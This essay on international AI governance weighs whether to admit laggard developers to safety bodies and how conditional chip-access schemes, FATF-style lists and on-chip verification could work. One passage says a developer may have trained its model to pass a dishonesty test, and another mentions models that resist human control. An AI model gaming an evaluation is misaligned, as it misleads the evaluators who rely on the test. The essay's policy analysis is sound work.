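
Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It expects members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. In 2025 the six companies agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not members at the time.

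Existing members must judge whether an applicant has a "strong commitment" to safety, and they compete with any company that applies. They could be too generous to a useful partner or too harsh on a rival. An outside measure, such as a published framework and a recent independent test, would be fairer.

The government network began work in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set out to involve more countries and cooperate on research, testing and guidance, but their founding statement required nothing of companies in their territories. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to AI measurement, evaluation and science.

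China is outside the network. It signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and in 2025 it set up an association as its counterpart to the foreign institutes.

Neither the network nor the Forum separates careful developers from laggards. The network includes the United States, home to xAI, and France, home to Mistral, and both companies failed the AI Safety Index. Meta belongs to the Forum despite its D+ on the index. The network leaves out China's government, and therefore also the state-backed Shanghai laboratory that has published one of the more serious safety frameworks.

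#### Respectability

People who oppose admitting laggards worry that a developer with weak safety practices will point to its membership instead of improving them. Meta's record gives this worry some support. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025, after joining the Forum, Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta first published that framework after joining, but the Seoul deadline, which fell at the same time, better explains the timing.

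There is a similar dispute over evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. Gyges thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

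METR's October review called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, which counts against the strongest version of this complaint, that METR exists to flatter Anthropic. But Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, which can acknowledge the criticism without acting on it. A safety body that admits a laggard would have the same problem unless it could expel members or at least criticise them in public.

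#### Contact without membership

Those who favour admitting laggards reply that exclusion ends contact and cuts off information. China's experience only partly supports this, because Chinese researchers and officials have other channels of contact. Representatives of China, the United States and 28 other countries contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety. The EU's AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. The two governments have also held talks on AI.

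All this contact went ahead without membership, but non-members don't receive confidential information, such as a warning that criminals have found a way around a safeguard used in many models. Keeping that warning from DeepSeek would harm the people its models could be used against more than it would harm the company. Still, the sender has to consider whether the warning would teach a careless developer, or anyone it told, how to carry out the attack.

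### What to give freely

The offers differ mainly in who loses when someone withholds them.

| Offer | Who loses most if it is withheld | Best terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of published models | Users and the public | Free, with or without the developer's consent |
| Tests before release | The public | Open to any developer that gives enough access and lets the evaluator publish |
| An evaluator's endorsement | The developer | Conditional on the results |
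| Written procedures, verification tools and fixes for known flaws | The public | Free |
| Techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities | The developer | Restricted to trusted, secure evaluators |
| Urgent warnings and technical meetings | The public | Free, without details that would help an attacker |
| Membership | The developer | Conditional, and easy to withdraw |

The terms for testing before release are a kind of condition, but their purpose is to make the test meaningful. A developer doesn't have to be safe already to qualify, since that requirement would exclude the models that most need testing.

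Membership, by contrast, should require a developer to meet the standard first. The body also needs a way to suspend members that later fall below it, since the European Union found it hard to discipline Hungary after Hungary joined. This condition probably won't reform many laggards by itself. xAI built a chatbot with tens of millions of users while outside the Forum, so it can manage without membership. But if any developer could join, customers couldn't use membership to judge safety, and careful members would have less reason to belong.

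## How would a standing scheme of conditional access work?

G42 got its chips through a private agreement, and the United States rewrote the terms several times afterwards. A standing scheme would apply one published set of conditions to everyone. Developers and governments would know in advance what they must do to get access, and nobody could gain by staying careless until a supplier offered a special deal. Researchers have proposed several such schemes for AI, and governments already run similar ones for banking and air travel.

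### Three proposals

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests that the United States and its democratic allies form a club around their control of advanced chips. Members would commit to

- regulate their own frontier developers, to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks
- share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out
- keep advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models away from non-members that could undercut the rules.

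The shared benefits might be cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. They would compensate countries for the cost of regulating. But O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips or model weights and then leave the club. Access to a model over the internet carries less of this risk, because the supplier can switch it off.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes dividing the work between two institutions, as governments did for nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would develop safety standards and check whether each country's regulation met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed the check. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are this advanced, so ordinary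 trade would continue. The agreement would need few founding members, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield would build the agreement in four steps. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry. Second, they would track who is responsible for each chip and audit the records at random. Third, they would require security features in the chips. Finally, they would withhold chips from countries with inadequate AI regulation. This order lets governments start before they agree on safety standards, but they could also stop after the third step, which would leave tighter export controls that gave nobody a reason to regulate AI.

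*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes restricting both imports and exports. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Members could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

The organisation could strengthen the scheme by making these bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one would then risk losing its own certificate. Without this rule, each country may hope that another will punish a rule-breaker, because doing so usually hurts the punisher too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could also unravel, because if a few large markets left, others might follow.

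| Proposal | Who judges a country | What it loses if it fails | How it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The club's own experts and other members, backed by powerful members' intelligence and diplomacy | Membership, and with it frontier chips and software | Membership is open to most states that accept the terms, but there is no procedure for readmission |
| Secure Chips Agreement | An international agency | Large purchases of the most advanced chips | Members reassess it once it complies |
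| Jurisdictional certification | An international organisation | AI inputs from members, and sales of AI products to them | It brings its laws and enforcement up to the standard and gains certification |

All three proposals apply their conditions to countries and leave companies to national regulators. Governments are more likely to accept this than foreign control of their AI industries, and it exposes fewer trade secrets. But Anthropic and xAI would share one American certificate, despite their very different safety records. The scheme would change xAI's practices only if the US government regulated the company properly, and O'Keefe concedes that governments may be lenient with their national champions. A careful developer in a badly regulated country would lose access to chips even if its own practices were safe.

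### The money-laundering lists

Both O'Keefe and Trager's team borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Visiting experts review each country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses goes on the "grey list" if it has agreed to fix them by set dates, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). If it doesn't cooperate, FATF can blacklist it.

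In October 2026 the FATF's blacklist, its worst category, consisted of Iran, North Korea and Burma, but the FATF did not treat all three equally severely. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) explains that the FATF wants governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only asks for extra checks on business with Burma.

Monaco's case shows how a country gets off the grey list. The FATF listed Monaco in June 2024, and Monaco worked through an agreed plan of reforms (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years later the FATF gave the reforms a preliminary pass, but inspectors still had to visit (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). Monaco came off the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The FATF doesn't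 release every country on schedule, and at the same meeting it put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

#### Does listing change behaviour?

The FATF imposes no formal restrictions on grey-listed countries. The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors penalize these countries instead, treating the list as a guide to risk and moving money elsewhere. She also found that listed countries became more likely to pass the laws the FATF wanted. One reason, according to a UCLA summary of her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, is that banks in a listed country lose foreign business and then lobby their government for reform.

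An AI scheme might find similar allies. If a country lost its supply of advanced chips, its cloud companies and universities would have good reason to demand better regulation, even if its leading developer opposed it.

It is less clear how much money listed countries lose. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. It covered 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Earlier studies mostly found smaller effects or none, although Morse found that inflows to banks fell by around 15% to 16%.

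Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) give a newer and much lower estimate in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper. They estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the listing from what investors had already done while the FATF was reviewing the country, so their figure leaves out some of the damage that a bad review causes. They also acknowledge that results in this field depend on which countries and listings researchers include.

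The lists could influence governments even if the actual loss from being listed were close to zero, because governments act on the loss they expect. This may work for a while, but if a listed country suffered little, others would worry less about being listed.

Banks are also unusually willing enforcers, because dropping clients in a small, risky country costs a large bank little and spares it extra checks. A chip maker that refuses a large customer loses far more, so an AI list would probably need to be backed by export law.

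#### Reform on paper

Neither Morse's findings nor the capital-flow estimates show that the lists reduce money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say that they measured pressure to comply, not crime. They also cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which governments pass the required laws without changing much else.

The FATF has tried to address this by grading both a country's laws and how well its system works in practice, and its latest round of reviews puts more weight on results. Trager and colleagues want something similar for AI. Otherwise, a country could earn a certificate by copying another country's licensing law and leaving enforcement to a regulator with no engineers.

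#### Who bears the cost

Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses fall mainly on emerging and developing economies. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This slow recovery gives countries more reason to avoid being listed but less reason to reform once they are. Just Security adds that aid donors and commercial lenders may treat an entire country as high-risk and suddenly slow or stop payments.

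Critics also think the lists are biased. Afronomicslaw's *Symposium on IFFs* points out that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan are among the largest providers of financial secrecy, but none has been listed for failing to meet the standards. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) also challenges the assumption that the process is infallible. Monaco's listing shows that wealth doesn't guarantee protection, though Monaco is tiny and has little influence over the FATF.

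An AI scheme could easily repeat this pattern. A poor country may have no AI regulator because it can't afford one, while a powerful country with a weak regulator may help write the standard. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff. O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive shared benefits to lead in deciding what those benefits should be. Both ideas would help countries that can't comply, but neither addresses a powerful country that chooses not to.

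### Airline safety

Aviation authorities use market access more directly. Trager and colleagues describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. If a regulator fails, the agency can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China likewise recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the international standard.

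The European Union's list also distinguishes between airlines from the same country. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, readmitted a few in 2009 after checking them, and cleared the rest by 2018. An AI scheme could likewise admit a careful developer from an uncertified country, provided that outsiders could inspect the developer without relying on the local regulator.

### Designing the conditions

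Whether the target is a country or a company, someone has to write the conditions, check compliance and act on the results. Each choice that improves the scheme also creates a way for it to fail.

#### Specific tests

A usable condition specifies the test, the evaluator, and what the developer must do if its model fails. A promise of "responsible development", like the one in Microsoft's agreement with G42, is too vague to check. Even with a specific test, a developer might train its model to pass, as xAI may have done when Grok 4.1 Thinking scored just under the company's dishonesty limit. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly.

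Tests also go out of date. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the compute used for leading models has doubled roughly every six months, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Any fixed compute threshold will therefore soon cover many more models than intended, and it will miss dangerous models trained efficiently enough to stay below it. The scheme needs a way to revise its tests, but a developer may see each revision as a new demand. A fixed timetable would help, along with a guarantee that any developer that passes keeps its access until the next scheduled test.

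#### Independent verification

A national regulator may protect its own companies, and reviewers from other member countries may be lenient because their own countries will be reviewed later. International inspectors are more independent, but they could pass secrets to their home governments. Trager and colleagues cite the belief that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn about nuclear technology. Each country will probably have to accept inspectors it did not choose, while keeping the right to object to particular people.

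Random checks reduce how much access inspectors need. Suppose a data centre has secretly sent 5% of its chips elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% of the chips are gone, the chance falls to 45%, and inspectors would need to ask for about 300 to get back to 95%. Random checks are therefore good at finding the large diversions needed to train a frontier model, but poor at finding small ones.

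#### Staged rewards

A supplier can deliver chips in batches, so that it still has some to withhold if the developer stops complying. Each batch has to be worth more to the developer than what it gives up by complying between deliveries. The scheme tends to fail after the last batch, when the developer has nothing left to lose, much as the EU lost leverage over new members once they had joined.

Belfield answers that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since a developer needs each new generation to remain competitive. As long as supply continues, there is always another batch to withhold. As in the Gulf, though, the threat of withholding future chips does little to prevent a single serious breach, so the first batches should be too small to train a dangerous model.

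#### Automatic loss of access

If members have to vote to punish a country, its allies can protect it. To make this harder, access would expire on a set date unless the inspectors renewed it, so anyone who wanted to excuse a violation would have to win a vote. Under the Validated End User programme, by contrast, an approval stands until officials decide to withdraw it.

Automatic penalties also punish some safe developers by mistake. Suppose a yearly test wrongly fails 5% of safe developers. Over five years, about 23% of them would lose access at least once, and others would wonder whether safety work was worth paying for. Requiring a second, independent test before ending access would reduce that figure to about 1%. But if each test catches 90% of cheats, only 81% will fail both. Since one cheat can do more harm than several honest developers prevent, a sensible compromise is to pause new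 deliveries after the first failure and end access after the second.

#### A stated way back

A developer that loses access needs to know how to regain it. The FATF's list of agreed reforms, followed by an inspection, is a good model. But if regaining access is too easy, a developer can cheat, apologise and still benefit.

The right length of suspension depends on how often inspectors catch cheats. If g is what the developer gains by cheating, p is the chance of being caught, and V is the value of a year's access, a suspension of T years deters cheating when

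p × V × T > g

If the gain from cheating is 20 and access is worth 100 a year, a suspension of about five months is enough to deter cheating when inspectors catch half the cheats. If they catch only one in ten, the suspension has to last more than two years. Better inspections therefore allow shorter suspensions, which members are less reluctant to impose.

The process for regaining access also has to last through changes of government. Leaving the decision to an international body would help somewhat, but no such body can force the United States to approve an export. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient for receiving AI exports, so a country could meet the standard and still get no chips.

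### Chips with built-in checks

Some conditions concern where the chips are, who uses them and for what. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check all three that could be in place within about a year. Exporters, accredited auditors or American officials could carry out the checks.

Timing a chip's replies can show roughly where it is. A computer at a known place sends a coded question to the chip, which answers using a key that only it holds. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can seem closer only if someone has copied its key. The method doesn't identify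 the chip's user, who may be renting it from another continent.

Cloud companies can already tell from their billing records how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Ansari reports that software trained on signals such as power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. However, nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

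| Check | What it would show | How ready it is, in Ansari's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How much compute a customer rents | Usable now |
| Recognising AI training from power and network use | Whether a customer is probably training a model | Usable now with honest customers, but needs more work against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
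| Meters built into chips | How much computation a chip has done | Needs research and development |

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most useful for verifying a treaty were the least developed. These include chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and hardware that stops computation when a limit is reached.

One way to build a meter is to scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which lets the chip keep working only while it has a valid licence. The blocks would occupy less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, but an attacker could reach each one separately. A second design puts a supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but might slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt chips' existing performance counters, but engineers designed these to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest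 against a determined cheat.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that such chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the firms started now, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, so a small group of countries might no longer be able to insist on the meters.

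Ansari argues that the meters should reliably show when someone has tampered with them, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but wouldn't have to be impossible to break. This is a reasonable standard if inspectors can visit and the penalty for tampering is large. But it offers little protection against a country that breaks the seals and expels the inspectors, as North Korea did.

#### Exports conditional on built-in checks

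In April 2026, Gomes, in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), proposed using such hardware as the basis for exports. Manufacturers would build secure checking modules into their chips and gain access to more markets in return. Governments would be able to check how buyers used the chips, even in countries they didn't trust. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- Every training run above a set size would create a signed record of how much computation it used and on which chips.
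- The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, which would block unauthorised copies.
- Chips would report their compliance at regular intervals, and those that missed a report would lose some of their capability.

A missed report would not shut a chip down completely, so a hospital with a broken connection could keep working. Sites that are never online could renew a licence by physical delivery. Older chips without the modules would remain in use for years, but Gomes argues that the scheme only has to cover new chips at first, as with the phase-out of leaded petrol.

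The proposal's main limitation is that these rules don't test whether a model is safe. A chip can record how much compute a developer used, but not whether the resulting model helps people build weapons or resists human control. Gomes acknowledges that the starting rules don't restrict what developers train or how they deploy it. The records would still help human evaluators, who could notice a large training run with no declared model.

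Buyers also have to trust the hardware. If the United States controlled the licences, it could disable the chips used by another country's hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Gomes suggests that regional bodies, perhaps linked to the African Union or ASEAN, could check compliance themselves. Chips could also be designed so that the rules change only if several governments sign the update. Both measures would make the scheme fairer but slower to respond to violations.

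### When a state can make its own chips

All these schemes are weaker against a state with its own chip industry. O'Keefe admits that if China succeeded in building one, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless China joined. Such a state would lose less by staying out, and it could sell chips to countries that had failed certification. A single alternative supplier could therefore reduce the scheme's leverage over every other country, just as countries that trade with the targets of American sanctions have weakened those sanctions.

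For now, China's chips are too few and too weak to have this effect on a large scale. Belfield thinks the most likely arrangement is one among American allies, because China objects to the export controls and the United States fears espionage. But he points out that even this arrangement would offer China more than the current controls do, since a country that met the standard could buy chips. China's leaders might not believe the offer, because Washington has so openly tried to preserve its lead.

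Import restrictions could do more in this case. A country that makes its own chips may still want to sell AI products abroad, and its companies would lose customers if the United States, Europe and Japan banned those products. Trager and colleagues' proposal therefore retains some leverage after the chip ban stops working. It would work best on paid services and on physical goods that contain AI. Open-weight models like DeepSeek's are much harder to block, and Trager's team acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

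The remaining option is to admit the rival as a full member with a say in the rules. The rival would open its data centres to inspectors in return for the right to inspect other members' data centres. One benefit would be knowing what its competitors were doing, which has some value even to a country with all the chips it needs. American developers would have to accept the same inspections, and the United States has never agreed to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.
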